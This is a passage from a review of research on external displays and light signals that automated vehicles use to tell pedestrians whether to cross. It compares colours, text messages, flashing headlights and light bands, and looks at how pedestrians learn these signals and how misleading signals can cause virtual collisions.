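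Bazilinskyy and colleagues attribute this split to the two ways of reading a coloured light. They are probably right, although some people may have missed the word "not" in a task that otherwise looked almost identical to the previous one. That oversight can't explain the whole pattern, because people who took part in only one experiment gave similar median ratings. The researchers recommend green for "please cross" and advise against both red and green for "do not cross". This fits the greater danger of misreading "do not cross", which can send somebody into the path of a moving car.

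They suggest cyan, yellow or purple for "do not cross" instead. Designers favour cyan, and it became the colour for marker lamps, because it has no established meaning in traffic. It is a doubtful choice, though, because pedestrians may give it a meaning anyway. *How should external human-machine interfaces behave?* (Bazilinskyy, Kooijman and colleagues, 2021), an online experiment with 1,434 participants, found that cyan encouraged people to cross about as much as green did. The shade was aquamarine, which is closer to green than pure cyan is. A survey by Dey and colleagues using pure cyan found it more neutral, though some participants also thought it close to green.

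Turquoise had a similar effect on a real car. *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (Chen, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) tested six light signals on 17 people at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The researchers parked a research vehicle at an imaginary crosswalk or 17 metres away from it, and participants pressed "stop" or "go" on a phone as quickly as they could, before anyone had explained the signals. Most pressed "go" for steady turquoise, which they described as calm and mellow. They were divided about steady amber because they couldn't tell whether it meant what the car was doing or what they should do.

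The study had very few participants, and the procedure may have pushed them towards reading the lights as instructions. They had just completed a reaction test with red and green lights that resembled traffic signals, and they had no button for "not sure". Still, the results agree with those from the aquamarine panel. A colour without an official meaning may still mean something to pedestrians, and a car that shows turquoise while driving on could mislead some of them.

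Colour causes fewer problems when a shape already makes the meaning clear. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) used a virtual car that projected a green zebra crossing once it had stopped. It argues that the stripes already showed that people could cross, so the choice between green and cyan mattered less, and that green was closer to ordinary traffic usage. The white-only rule in UN Regulation No. 149 would forbid this projection on real roads where it applies.

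### Instructions and statements about the car

Words can remove the ambiguity of colour, but the designer must still choose between an instruction, such as "walk", and a message about the vehicle's state, such as "stopping". Participants generally find instructions clearer, but most reviews recommend vehicle-state messages.

Eisma, Reiff and colleagues (2021), in *External human-machine interfaces*, compared messages that instruct pedestrians with messages that describe what the car is doing. They analysed the responses of 103 engineering students in a laboratory in Delft, who saw photographs of a car with one of six messages in white letters and pressed a key to say whether they could cross. The students rated "walk" at 8.74 out of 10 for clarity and "don't walk" at 9.05, compared with 7.19 for "braking" and 7.60 for "driving". They also agreed more about what to do, and decided faster,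 when they saw the instructions than when they saw "braking".

"Go" and "stop" had the worst scores, 6.66 and 5.75, because either word could refer to the pedestrian or the car. Most students took the words as addressed to them, crossing for "go" and waiting for "stop". In the survey by Fridman and colleagues, most people had instead assumed that "stop" meant the car was stopping. Eisma and colleagues suggest that the red letters in that survey reminded people of a brake light. This is possible, but red letters made people less willing to cross in the 2019 survey, so the explanation is uncertain. Eisma and colleagues' advice to keep both words off vehicles is sound whether or not the explanation is correct.

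*Crowdsourced Assessment of 227 Text-Based eHMIs for a Crossing Scenario* (Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter, 2022) is the largest comparison, with 227 messages in English and Spanish. Each of the 908 participants saw 80 of the messages on a photograph of a car and moved a slider to show whether they would cross. Their answers were closer to a definite yes or no when the message was an instruction. Many messages about what the vehicle was doing got average answers near the middle of the scale, such as 46 out of 100 for "yielding" and 51 for "I'm slowing down". Negative messages such as "won't go" were the most confusing, with answers spread widely around an average of 48.

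People also responded to English instructions about a quarter of a second faster than to other English messages of the same length. Each additional character added about 0.06 seconds, so an instruction about four characters longer than the alternative would lose this advantage. Participants responded by moving a slider on a computer, which took most of them several seconds, so these times are a poor guide to how long a pedestrian would need at the kerb.

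Bazilinskyy and colleagues warn that a persuasive message isn't necessarily desirable. "Cross please" could be dangerous if the pedestrian obeys without checking the road. This is the main objection to instructions. A car may display "walk" for a woman at the crossing, while a man further along the kerb, whom the car has not detected, also sees it and steps out. Or the car may have stopped for the right person without detecting a vehicle approaching from the opposite direction. The manufacturer could then face a claim for telling somebody to cross when it was unsafe.

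In their 2026 review, Tran and colleagues report that earlier reviews broadly agree on vehicle-state messages, although study participants sometimes prefer instructions. According to these reviews, a message should inform pedestrians and leave the decision to them. Carmakers have made the same argument, and Volvo warned in 2018 against telling others what to do next. Vehicle-state messages also have a technical advantage, because a car can display "braking" whenever it brakes but has to recognise a pedestrian before it can sensibly display "walk".

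Traffic already contains many instructions, such as the green walking figure and a driver's wave, and supporters of instructions on vehicles can cite these as precedents. The precedents are weaker than they seem because a display on a bumper can't hold back other traffic, and it can't single out one person as a wave usually does.

The experiments are also weaker evidence for instructions than their results suggest. Nearly all of them used still photographs of a single car. Participants who saw "braking" in a photograph had only the word to go on, whereas a pedestrian in the street could also see the car slowing, which would support the message. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge that "braking" may be easier to understand on a moving car. The Nottingham campus study put the words "giving way" on a real car, but it included no instruction for comparison.

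A vehicle-state message doesn't remove the danger from a second vehicle. If another car is coming, "stopping" is still true and "walk" is bad advice, but a pedestrian may step out after reading either. The vehicle-state message is more certain to reduce the car's responsibility for the decision to cross than to reduce the risk. Reviews seem right to prefer it for a single car that cannot control the rest of the road, but their argument is mostly about foreseeable failures, and the comparisons described here did not test it with several pedestrians and vehicles.

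Eisma and colleagues suggest "safe to cross" as an alternative when the car's sensors are confident that the whole crossing is clear. This would be harder to justify than "walk" because it makes a claim about every other vehicle nearby. Drive.ai's "Waiting for you to cross" may be a better compromise. It describes the car's behaviour and makes clear what that means for the pedestrian, and it was among the clearest concepts in the 2019 survey. However, it needs more room, takes longer to read and could still reach the wrong person.

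### Language and literacy

All these results depend on people being able to read the message. In the 2019 survey of company concepts, people from English-speaking countries rated English text clearer than others did, although both groups still ranked it first. The comparison of 227 messages included 47 in both English and Spanish. Its Spanish-speaking participants found the Spanish versions more persuasive, while English speakers had difficulty with them.

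Translation can also change what a message means. The Spanish version of "go" in that experiment was "vamos", which is closer to "let's go" and leaves unclear who is going. "Yielding" became "dejándole cruzar", or "letting you cross", which mentions the pedestrian, unlike the English. Differences between the English and Spanish results may therefore partly reflect differences in meaning. Tone also matters. In a study by Lanzer and colleagues, a polite message made Chinese participants more likely to comply but had no such effect on German participants.

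Online surveys probably underestimate these problems, because people who complete an English questionnaire can usually read at least some English, unlike many tourists and most young children. Text also excludes adults who cannot read and anyone too far away to make out the letters. Bazilinskyy and colleagues note that rain makes displays harder to read, and that pedestrians may notice a light from the corner of an eye but have to look directly at a word to read it.

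In the Chinese survey, however, participants over 60 rated text higher than most younger groups did, and people without a driving licence liked it more than licence holders did. People who knew very little about traffic rules also tended to rate it highly. Guo and colleagues attribute this to text needing no explicit learning. Road symbols mainly help people who have learned them, so someone who reads well but doesn't know the traffic rules may be better off with words.

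Symbols only partly solve the language problem. Tran and colleagues report that both text and icons can be difficult to understand across cultures. Combining them would help people who understand only one, and adding colour can help if it matches the meaning of the text and icon. Kandil and colleagues found in an experiment on pedestrian signals that people responded faster and more accurately to a green walking figure and a red standing figure than to the same figures with the colours swapped. This would favour a green walking figure over a turquoise one on a car, but a walking figure is still an instruction and has the same problems as the word "walk".

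### How the surrounding scene changes the meaning

People use context to interpret a signal. The word "stop" is clear on a road sign, or when a parent shouts it to a child at the kerb, because the situation shows who should stop. On the front of an approaching car, it can mean either that the car will stop or that the pedestrian should. A plain white panel is also ambiguous, and one participant in the 2019 survey thought it might be part of the car's ordinary lights.

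*Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions* (Eisele, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at the Technical University of Dresden, reports five experiments. In one, the situation around the car and the pedestrian significantly affected how people understood the car's message. Another showed that people could misinterpret signals that did not match their expectations. In a third, the signals influenced decisions about crossing, but the car's speed and distance remained crucial.

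These findings suggest that clarity scores from photographs may not hold on a street. A walking figure on a car stopped at a painted crossing matches what people expect to see there. The same figure on a car stopped in the middle of a block could mean that the car is letting somebody cross, that it has detected a pedestrian or that people are getting out. It could also make the pedestrian look for a crossing that isn't there.

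## Flashing headlights compared with a pulsing light band

Almost every car has headlights, and drivers in Britain often flash them to let others go first. An automated vehicle could do the same without any new equipment. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers at the University of Leeds compared this signal with the slowly pulsing cyan band that the European project interACT had developed. When asked, people judged the two signals similarly. But when they had to cross a virtual road, the headlights influenced them far more, and some walked into cars that were not going to stop.

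### Similar ratings in 2019

Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Messages Conveyed by Automated Vehicles*, asked 20 people to match ten signals to three messages: that the car was giving way, driving itself or about to move off. The signals included flashing headlights, a band of cyan light around the car, a single cyan lamp and beeps. The band pulsed slowly (once every 2.5 seconds) or fast (twice a second). In one task, participants rated from 1 to 6 how well each signal conveyed a message. For "I am giving way", the headlights averaged 4.18 and the slow band 3.93.

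These averages are uncertain because a technical fault lost some of the data, leaving only 11 ratings for the headlights and 14 for the slow band. The ten signals did not differ reliably from one another on this message, even though their averages ranged from 2.24 to 4.58. There are too few ratings to conclude that the headlights and the band were equally clear.

The designs did differ in the other task, in which participants wore a headset, saw two cars side by side and chose the one that better conveyed the message. The headlights clearly did best for "I am giving way" and reliably beat the slow band. Only the fast band, with or without beeps, came close. Participants rated the slow band best for "I am in automated mode", giving it 5.33, compared with 1.82 for the headlights.

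This counted against the slow band as a yielding signal, since a pedestrian who thinks it means that the car is driving itself learns nothing about whether the car will stop. The fast band had a more dangerous fault, because participants rated it highly both for giving way and for being about to move off, which call for opposite responses from a pedestrian. The Leeds researchers used the slow band in their later experiments.

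### Crossing times in a walk-in simulator

In *Learning to interpret novel eHMI*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2022) had 40 people walk across a virtual residential street projected around them in a room nine metres long and four metres wide. Half met cars with flashing headlights, and the other half met cars with a pulsing light band. Nobody told them what either signal meant.

In each trial, two cars approached from the right, two to five seconds apart, and the participant could cross between them. In half of the trials, the second car drove on at a constant speed. In the other half, it started braking 38.5 metres away and stopped just short of the participant's path. Half of the braking cars displayed the signal from the moment they started braking, and no car displayed it without stopping.

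The researchers measured how much earlier people set off when a braking car showed a signal than when it did not. The average gain was 1.10 seconds for the headlights and 0.21 seconds for the band. The experiment had three blocks, each with 12 signalled trials per person. Averaging the crossing times in the paper's appendix gives the following gains for each block.

| Signal | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
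|---|---|---|---|
| Headlights | 1.43 s | 0.89 s | 0.95 s |
| Band | 0.04 s | 0.26 s | 0.27 s |

The headlights worked immediately, while the band had practically no effect in the first block. Lee and colleagues conclude that people needed at least 12 encounters to learn what the band meant. That is plausible, but the band's later gain was small and uneven. When the researchers tested the 12 combinations of speed and gap separately, the headlights made a reliable difference in six and the band in only one.

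Neither signal had much chance to help when the gap was long. With a five-second gap, a car travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h) was 67 metres away when the gap opened. It began to brake and signal about two seconds later, when many people had already started crossing.

The headlights' advantage also has two parts: people in the headlights group set off about 0.6 seconds earlier than the band group when the car signalled, but about 0.3 seconds later when it braked without a signal. With 20 people in each group, the later start could be chance, or people who had seen some cars flash may have begun to distrust the cars that didn't. In that case, putting a clear signal on some cars would make pedestrians slower to cross in front of the others.

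The headlights were also easier to see. In a final block, participants pressed a button as soon as they noticed the signal. They noticed the headlights at 31.3 metres and the band at 27.8 metres. A car at these speeds covers the 3.5-metre difference in about 0.3 seconds, so earlier visibility could explain up to half of the 0.6-second lead. Lee and colleagues attribute the rest to familiarity, because few people set off when the band came into view. However, they acknowledge that projected headlights do not shine like real ones. The difference in visibility could be larger on a street.

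Participants' own reports again showed little of the difference in behaviour. After crossing ahead of the second car, they rated their agreement that they had felt safe on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 3.38 with the headlights and 3.44 with the band.

### The band at a zebra crossing

The band did better at a junction. Madigan, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian interactions with automated vehicles*, tested it in the same simulator with 38 people aged 22 to 58. The participants stood at a crossroads while a car approached from their right or from the road opposite and stopped at the junction. The car then either accelerated across their path or gave way, creeping forward for four seconds and stopping again. Half of the cars that gave way displayed the band as soon as they began to creep. The participants had a zebra crossing in one set of trials and an unmarked road in the other.

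The band made people set off 0.6 seconds earlier on average. This difference came from the trials without a zebra crossing, and the band had no reliable effect when there was one. Madigan and colleagues conclude that an external interface is most useful where it is unclear who has priority. This fits the Boston videos, in which gestures were more common in ambiguous situations.

The zebra crossing itself had a much larger effect, making people start to cross nearly three seconds earlier. It is also a familiar signal, although it is part of the road rather than the car, and people relied on it even when the car was not going to give way. In those trials, a third of crossings on the zebra began while the car was still slowing for the junction, compared with 11 per cent on the unmarked road. Under the British rules of the time, drivers had to give way only once somebody had stepped onto the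 crossing, so the stripes did not guarantee that an approaching car would stop.

Many participants never worked out what the band meant. Of the 31 people interviewed, 10 said they were completely unsure, although each had seen it in at least a dozen trials. When the interviewers asked what information people had used, 13 mentioned the car's turn indicators and only 6 mentioned the band. In a questionnaire, 18 participants said the band had influenced them, and 12 of these had understood it correctly. Only the 18 who reported being influenced crossed earlier when the band was on.

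### When the car is slowing for something else

In the 2022 and 2023 experiments, a car that displayed a signal always stopped for the pedestrian. In *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when such a car sometimes doesn't stop. A pedestrian can easily assume that a car is slowing for them when it is slowing for traffic ahead.

Thirty people wore headsets and stood beside a virtual one-lane street, 4.2 metres wide. On their left, 34 metres away, two cars were waiting at a red light. Two more cars approached from the right at 30 mph, three seconds apart. The first drove past and braked to join the queue. As soon as it had passed, the second car, now 40 metres away, also began to brake. What it did next depended on the trial:

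- In 24 of every 30 trials it was giving way, and stopped three metres short of the participant's path.
- In the other six it was slowing for the red light. It braked more gently and drove across the path, at a speed that works out at about 27 km/h.

Participants could cross between the two cars or stay where they were. Each completed 30 trials with headlights, 30 with the band and 30 with no signal, and the order of the three sets varied between participants. The signal came on whenever the second car began to brake, whatever the reason. The headlights flashed three times, while the band pulsed until the car had passed. As before, nobody explained the signals to the participants.

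The researchers excluded one participant whom the car had hit in 17 of the 18 trials in which it did not give way. The remaining 29 set off in 41 to 47 per cent of trials while the car was still more than 39 metres away, too early for a signal to matter much. In many others, they waited until it had nearly stopped. A signal was most likely to make a difference when the car was 6 to 39 metres away and people had to judge why it was slowing. The table shows the share of trials in which they set off at these distances. The last two columns cover only the trials in which the car did not give way.

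| Signal | Set off at 6–39 m, car giving way | Set off at 6–39 m, car not giving way | Crossed at any distance, car not giving way | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlights | 34% | 17% | 57% | 11 |
| Band | 21% | 7% | 54% | 1 |
| None | 21% | 11% | 57% | 2 |

At the intermediate distances, people set off more often with flashing headlights than with the light band or no signal. Both differences were reliable, but the difference between the band and no signal was not. People could also partly tell from the car's motion whether it was giving way. Even with headlights, they set off half as often when the car wasn't giving way as when it was. So people with headlights did not ignore the car's motion altogether, but the headlights made them readier to cross whether or not it was giving way.

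This helped when the car gave way, because people crossed without waiting for it to stop. When the car did not give way, 11 of the 14 collisions happened with flashing headlights, or about one for every nine crossings in front of a car that was not stopping, compared with about one in 50 with no signal. The difference between the headlights and each of the other conditions was statistically reliable.

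Almost the same number of people crossed in front of a car that was not giving way whether it used headlights, the light band or no signal, so the difference must lie in when they set off. The second car reached the participant's path about 3.8 seconds after the first had passed, and walking across the lane takes roughly three seconds. Somebody who set off immediately would usually get across, but somebody who hesitated for a second, saw the flash and then stepped out might not. The measured times fit this explanation, since people in these trials set off about a tenth of a second later on average with headlights than with the band or no signal.

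The 2019 ratings did not predict this. The ratings for the headlights and the slow band differed by a quarter of a point on a six-point scale, but the headlights led to 11 collisions and the band to one. The ratings measured how well a signal expresses "I am giving way", and a signal that expresses this well will also be more convincing when the vehicle is not giving way.

The signal was false here because the virtual car flashed its headlights every time it braked. A human driver slowing for a red light would have no reason to flash at a pedestrian, but a manufacturer might well link an external signal to the brakes, which is simpler than working out whom the car is stopping for. A display reading "braking" would have been accurate in all of these trials, but some people took the flashed headlights to mean more than that, as an invitation to cross.

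### How far familiarity explains the collisions

The few collisions involved only five people, so replacing two or three participants could have changed the total considerably, even though the statistical analysis allowed for repeated trials by the same person. Participants may also have been less careful than on a real road, because a virtual collision doesn't hurt and they had to decide whether to cross 90 times in about 45 minutes. It is safer to conclude that headlights can lead people into the path of a car than to treat one collision in nine crossings as an estimate of the risk.

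The participants were also young, between 20 and 36, and the researchers recruited them through social media and notices in the students' union. Older pedestrians may walk more slowly or be more cautious. The street had one lane and no other pedestrians. A second lane of traffic or a group of people stepping out together could change the effect of either signal.

A larger problem is that the headlights differed from the band in more than familiarity. They were visible from further away, flashed abruptly and lit up the road, while the band brightened and dimmed over two and a half seconds. A car that gave way took about five and a half seconds to stop, long enough for only two full pulses. Participants may also have taken the slow band for a sign of automated driving, as people did in 2019. To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers would need an unfamiliar signal as conspicuous as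 headlights. The fast-pulsing band might have worked, but the Leeds team did not test it in these crossing experiments.

The researchers also did not measure how familiar the participants were with flashed headlights. All of them had lived in the UK for at least ten months, but their average stay was under eight years and their average age was 25, so many had probably grown up elsewhere. Some may have learned a different meaning for the flash, or none. Familiarity is still a reasonable explanation, especially since the headlights worked from the first block in 2022, but the experiments do not prove it.

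Participants became more careful with experience. Nine of the 11 collisions with headlights happened on the first or second trial in a set when the car flashed but did not give way. The first such trial was always the fifth in the set, after four cars had flashed and stopped. None of the 11 collisions involved people who met the headlights in the last of the three sets. As the trials went on, people tended to wait longer before starting to cross when a signalling car was giving way. When it was not giving way, they increasingly either crossed at once or stayed put. This pattern remained when Lee and colleagues left out the five people who had been hit.

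It is encouraging that people learned, but they learned from being misled, and on a real road they might be injured the first time. People can also come to overtrust a novel signal once they have learned it, so the band's single collision does not show that it would stay safe. Perhaps the band led few people to step out only because few understood it.

### An unofficial and local convention

The British habit of flashing to give way has no official support. Under rule 110 of the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, drivers should flash their headlights only to show that they are there. Under rule 111, nobody should assume that a flash is an invitation to proceed. Lee and colleagues describe flashing to give way as not legally acceptable, which is slightly too strong, because rules in the Code with legal force contain the words "MUST" or "MUST NOT"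 and cite the law, and neither of these rules does. Even so, a manufacturer that adopted the signal would be building cars that do what official guidance tells drivers not to do.

In motoring columnist Honest John's *Should flashing headlights as a signal be added to the Highway Code?* (2011), a reader argued that a flash "virtually invariably" means "I am giving way" and that the Code should be changed to recognise this. Honest John found this logical, but passed on an objection from Peter Rodger, the chief examiner of a British advanced-driving organisation, that drivers can mean different things by a flash and interpret it in different ways.

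A petition to the UK Parliament, *flashing headlights should mean 'you have my permission to go'*, made a similar request during the 2010–2015 parliament. It noted that the same flash can currently mean both "don't go, I'm here" and "you can go", and described this ambiguity as a suspected cause of crashes. That is a fair argument for settling on one meaning, and also a good reason not to assume that everybody already shares one.

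Safe Driving for Life's *Driving examiners give advice about flashing headlights* gives an example of the confusion. One driver flashes, another pulls out of a side road, and a third has to brake hard to avoid a collision. The flash could have been meant for either of the other two drivers. Pedestrians have the same difficulty, because headlights shine on everyone in front of the car. The car's speed also matters. Lee and colleagues (2019) suggest that a flash from a slowing vehicle may mean "I am yielding", while one from a fast vehicle may mean that others should not step out.

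Little formal evidence shows that the British public understands a flash as giving way. The Leeds papers cite motoring websites, including Driving Test Tips' *Flashing Headlights*, which lists letting somebody go among several uses. Drivers also flash to warn of speed cameras or hazards, to greet people they know and to intimidate others. Pedestrians may not see the signal often, since drivers hardly ever flashed in the street observations described earlier. People may know the convention mainly from driving or being passengers.

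Drivers in other countries use the flash differently. According to *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a double flash in Hungary can mean that the driver is giving way or saying thank you. In Italy it is a warning, and in Germany it means the driver intends to overtake or change lanes. A Hungarian pedestrian in Italy could mistake the warning for an offer to give way and step out in front of the car.

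The list is only a rough guide, because Dong and colleagues drew partly on blogs and may have mixed up headlights with hazard lights. They say that a flash in the UK warns that the vehicle has a problem or must stop urgently, which sounds more like hazard lights and does not match the habit described in Leeds. They also report that drivers in some parts of Italy flash to thank or greet people. Despite these doubts about the list, the meanings vary enough that a carmaker could not safely take a signal tested in Leeds and use it across Europe.

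### Trust depends on how reliably people use a signal

How much people trust a signal also seems to depend on where they learned to drive. Sheppard, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-cultural effects on drivers’ use of explicit and implicit communicative cues*, compared 83 British and 100 Malaysian students with driving licences. The researchers studied turn indicators, which have the same official meaning in both countries. Malaysian road users reportedly use them less consistently, and one study found that motorcyclists there signalled only about 40 per cent of the times they should have.

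The students watched two-second clips of a car or motorcycle approaching a junction and judged whether it would turn. The clips came from both countries and ended just before the vehicle turned or drove on. In half of them the indicator was misleading, either flashing when the vehicle went straight or staying off when it turned. The researchers scored how well the students could tell turning from going straight, with 0 meaning no better than guessing.

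| Group | Indicator correct | Indicator misleading |
|---|---|---|
| British drivers | 2.71 | 0.62 |
| Malaysian drivers | 2.46 | 1.79 |

British drivers did slightly better than Malaysian drivers when the indicator was correct and much worse when it was misleading. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that British drivers relied heavily on the indicator, while Malaysian drivers paid more attention to the vehicle's position and movement. Each habit makes sense where drivers learned it. Watching the indicator is quick and usually right where most drivers signal properly, but drivers who often meet unsignalled turns need other cues.

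The Malaysian group was more accurate overall, but only because half of the signals were misleading, a far higher share than on an ordinary road. The comparison also doesn't prove that reliability caused the difference. The countries differ in other ways, including the number of motorcycles, and the students were mostly inexperienced drivers watching videos. But the result agrees with the 2024 experiment, in which people grew more cautious after cars had flashed without giving way.

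A carmaker could make its automated vehicles flash their headlights only when stopping for a pedestrian, which would give people good reason to trust them. But it could not control how human drivers use their headlights. If pedestrians learned from automated vehicles that a flash means it is safe to cross, they might also step out in front of a driver who was flashing to warn them not to cross.

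## How quickly people learn a signal they have never seen

Familiar signals have less of an advantage if people learn new ones quickly. In the Leeds simulator, pedestrians needed at least a dozen encounters before an unexplained light band had much effect on when they crossed. Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *From Visions to Reality*, cite a study by Avsar and colleagues in which participants understood a light band after at most three encounters. These results don't necessarily conflict, because people may understand a light well before they trust it enough to step into the road.

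### Learning from repeated encounters

*Learning a Simple Directional eHMI* (2026) followed 30 people through 32 virtual-reality trials. A cyan strip along the bottom of the car's windscreen glowed faintly while the car drove on. When the car was giving way, one segment of the strip brightened and moved sideways to match the pedestrian's position. Half the participants first watched a video of about three minutes that explained the strip, and the others had to work it out. Participants pressed a button as soon as they felt safe to cross.

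When the car gave way, people who had seen the video pressed the button 1.35 seconds earlier with the strip than without it. For those who had not seen the video, the difference was 0.48 seconds. Both groups also responded about a tenth of a second faster with each trial, but the published results do not show whether the strip's effect grew. Most of the evidence that people learned the signal comes from their ratings.

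After each trial, participants rated how safe they had felt and how much they trusted the vehicle, on scales from 1 to 7. Among those who had seen the video, the strip raised both ratings from the first trial onward. Among those who had not, it made almost no difference at first, but its effect grew until it slightly exceeded the effect in the video group. The published coefficients suggest that this happened at about the sixth or seventh encounter, assuming that repetitions of each condition were counted separately.

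In the group without the video, the coefficients imply that more than half of the growing difference came from people feeling less safe when the car gave way without a signal. Their felt safety fell by about 0.13 points per encounter in that case, and rose by about 0.08 points per encounter when the strip signalled. The video also seems to have lowered ratings of the unsignalled car from the start. Flashing headlights may have had the same effect at Leeds, by making people warier of cars that didn't flash.

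With 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences between the groups. The strip's moving segment is meant to help people work out whom the signal is for, but participants did not have to do this because the experiment had only one car and one pedestrian.

For *Pedestrians’ Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles*, Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth (2022) spread the encounters over three sessions within five days. They analysed data from 17 people aged 21 to 26, who stood outdoors while a real car approached at 20 km/h. Participants held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. In each session, an ordinary car approached four times, then an apparently driverless car with a light band on its roof approached 20 times.

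For seven participants, the band only showed that the car was driving itself. For the other ten, the segment nearest them also lit up, and it pulsed when the car was giving way. For the cases where the car gave way, the table shows how much of its approach, from 40 to 2 metres away, participants spent holding the button down.

| Car | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless, with light band | 80% | 83% | 86% |
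| Ordinary, with visible driver | 70% | 80% | 84% |

Only the increase for the ordinary car was statistically reliable. Participants already knew how ordinary cars behave, so they had probably become more comfortable with the button or more confident that the test car would stop. Studies therefore cannot treat all improvement over repeated trials as evidence of learning a signal, because some of it would have happened without a signal.

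Joisten and colleagues think the pulsing light helped at close range. By the third session, the people who saw it felt safe in every trial once the car was within 10 metres, while the others still became less confident at about 5 metres. This is plausible, but the groups were very small, and the overall difference between the two versions of the light was not reliable. Practice did not make people bolder in front of cars that drove past. They held the button down for just under half of the approach in all three sessions.

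Hochman, Parmet and Oron-Gilad (2020) also found a learning effect over time for words and symbols. In *Pedestrians' Understanding of a Fully Autonomous Vehicle's Intent to Stop*, they showed 20 people simulated street scenes in which a car displayed text or a symbol on a red or green background. People tended to look at the display before deciding, but they did not always do what it suggested, and they tended to hesitate when they followed it.

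### What an explanation adds

A short explanation can work quickly. In an experiment reported in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020), participants read in the consent form that a car was giving way if its light band was on, and that it might or might not stop if the band was off. They also had one practice trial with the light. They rated their understanding of the car highly from the start.

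By contrast, Madigan and colleagues used the same simulator but explained nothing, and many participants never worked out what the light band meant. Kaleefathullah and colleagues used a different band, which was white, pulsed about three times as fast, and had been made brighter after people in pilot tests overlooked an earlier version. Still, a sentence or two of explanation seems to have taught people more than many encounters without one.

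A simulator study by BMW supports the same conclusion. According to Lau and colleagues, pedestrians' crossing times in that study did not differ between several light signals, but people set off earlier once they had instructions. For their own experiment, Lau and colleagues explained and demonstrated a cyan light band to 43 people and gave them three practice trials. On a test track, the participants then crossed earlier in front of a van with a pulsing band than in front of one with a steady band or no light. They had all learned the signal minutes before, so the result shows how it works on people who already understand it.

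Liu and Hirayama (2023), in *Pre-instruction for Pedestrians Interacting Autonomous Vehicles with eHMI*, tested an advance explanation of a car's display on 32 people aged 23 to 68 in an underground car park in Japan. A real car with a hidden driver moved at walking pace, stopped for them and then displayed the word "ugokimasen" ("not moving"). The word was easy to read but ambiguous, because a pedestrian could also think the car had broken down.

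Participants met the car five times in each of four conditions, always in the same order. In the first, a visible driver waved them across. In the second, the car had neither a driver nor a display, and in the third it had the display. Before the fourth, Liu and Hirayama demonstrated the display and explained that the word appeared after the car had detected the participant and stopped, and that it would blink twice before the car moved off.

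After the explanation, people found the car easier to understand and predict, and their ratings of safety and hesitation matched those for the car with a visible driver. Their walking speed also became more consistent. Some of the improvement could be due to practice, because by then they had met the car 15 times, five of them with the display, and it had always stopped. The explanation probably did help people understand the blinking, which most would not connect with a car moving off.

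Explaining the design helped less when it was more complicated. In *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, several cars coordinated their signals, and a projected zebra crossing stayed red while the second lane was unsafe. The designers wanted the red stripes to mean that people could proceed with extra care. Half of the 32 participants learned about the system beforehand, but this only slightly affected how they perceived it. The red stripes confused people, perhaps because the intended meaning conflicted with what they already associated with red.

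### Light bands on a university road

In most of these experiments, participants knew the study was about automated vehicles. In *Go Ahead, Please!* (2022), a study at the Technical University of Munich, researchers instead told 30 people, mostly students, that the study was testing the accuracy of smartphone location tracking. Participants walked a set route and repeatedly met a BMW i3 whose driver sat hidden under a seat cover. The road was on university property, but other vehicles and pedestrians also used it.

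The car displayed three cyan signals from the interACT project. The first was the slowly pulsing band also tested at Leeds. In the second, only a short section lit up and followed the pedestrian to show that the car had detected them. The third combined the pulsing band with a lamp aimed at the pedestrian. Each participant encountered each signal three times and the car without a signal three times.

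| Signal | Average time before crossing |
|---|---|
| Pulsing band | 1.41 s |
| Pulsing band and lamp | 1.54 s |
| Section following the pedestrian | 1.71 s |
| None | 2.30 s |

The researchers measured these times from when the car began to brake and the light came on. People set off reliably earlier with the pulsing band, with or without the lamp, than with no signal. The section that followed them made no reliable difference. The gain of nearly a second is much larger than the band's gain in the Leeds simulator, but conditions in Munich were more favourable because the car stopped every time, so people could safely cross on seeing any light, even if they did not know what it meant. The researchers also had to discard the data from one of the two meeting points, and the statistics imply that the comparison of times covers only 23 people.

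It is less clear what participants thought the lights meant. Of the 29 people whose data the researchers kept, 27 said in interviews that they had noticed the pulsing band, 27 the moving section and only 13 the lamp. Three mistook the lamp for a camera, and some people described the cyan light as green. When asked which signal was easiest to understand, 13 people chose the pulsing band and 13 the moving section, but the interviewers had already explained the signals, so these answers don't show how many people had understood either one on the road.

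Twenty-one people said they had always felt well enough informed about what the car would do next. When they gave reasons, 16 mentioned its braking and 11 its lights. *Go Ahead, Please!* describes a study by Hensch and colleagues that is a better guide to how an unprepared public would respond to such signals. They questioned people who happened to walk past a car with a light bar in a parking garage in Chemnitz. These passers-by understood the light signals poorly and only partly trusted them, although they generally found the idea of light signals useful.

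### When a signal people have learned is wrong

People who have learned to rely on a new signal can be harmed if it is wrong. Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested this at Leeds with 60 people aged 18 to 35, who each tried to cross a virtual one-lane road 50 times. A car came around a corner at 30 mph and either stopped or drove past. In the ordinary trials, the car's white light band came on only when the car was going to stop, though some cars stopped without showing it.

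For one group of participants, the light came on a second before the car began to brake, and for the other, a second after. The researchers expected the early light to make people more careless, because it encouraged them to cross before they could see the car slowing. In the ordinary trials, people with the early light did cross sooner.

By the 37th trial, each participant had seen the light 18 times, not counting practice, and the car had stopped each time. In that trial, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept the same speed and reached the crossing point less than three seconds later. Most people had walked to the edge of the road and paused there. Some stepped out as soon as the light came on. A few retreated in time, but others walked into the car's path.

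After another 12 ordinary trials, six of them with the light, the signal failed again. The table shows how many people were on the road as the car passed.

| When the light normally came on | First failure | Second failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second before braking | 10 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| 1 second after braking | 9 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

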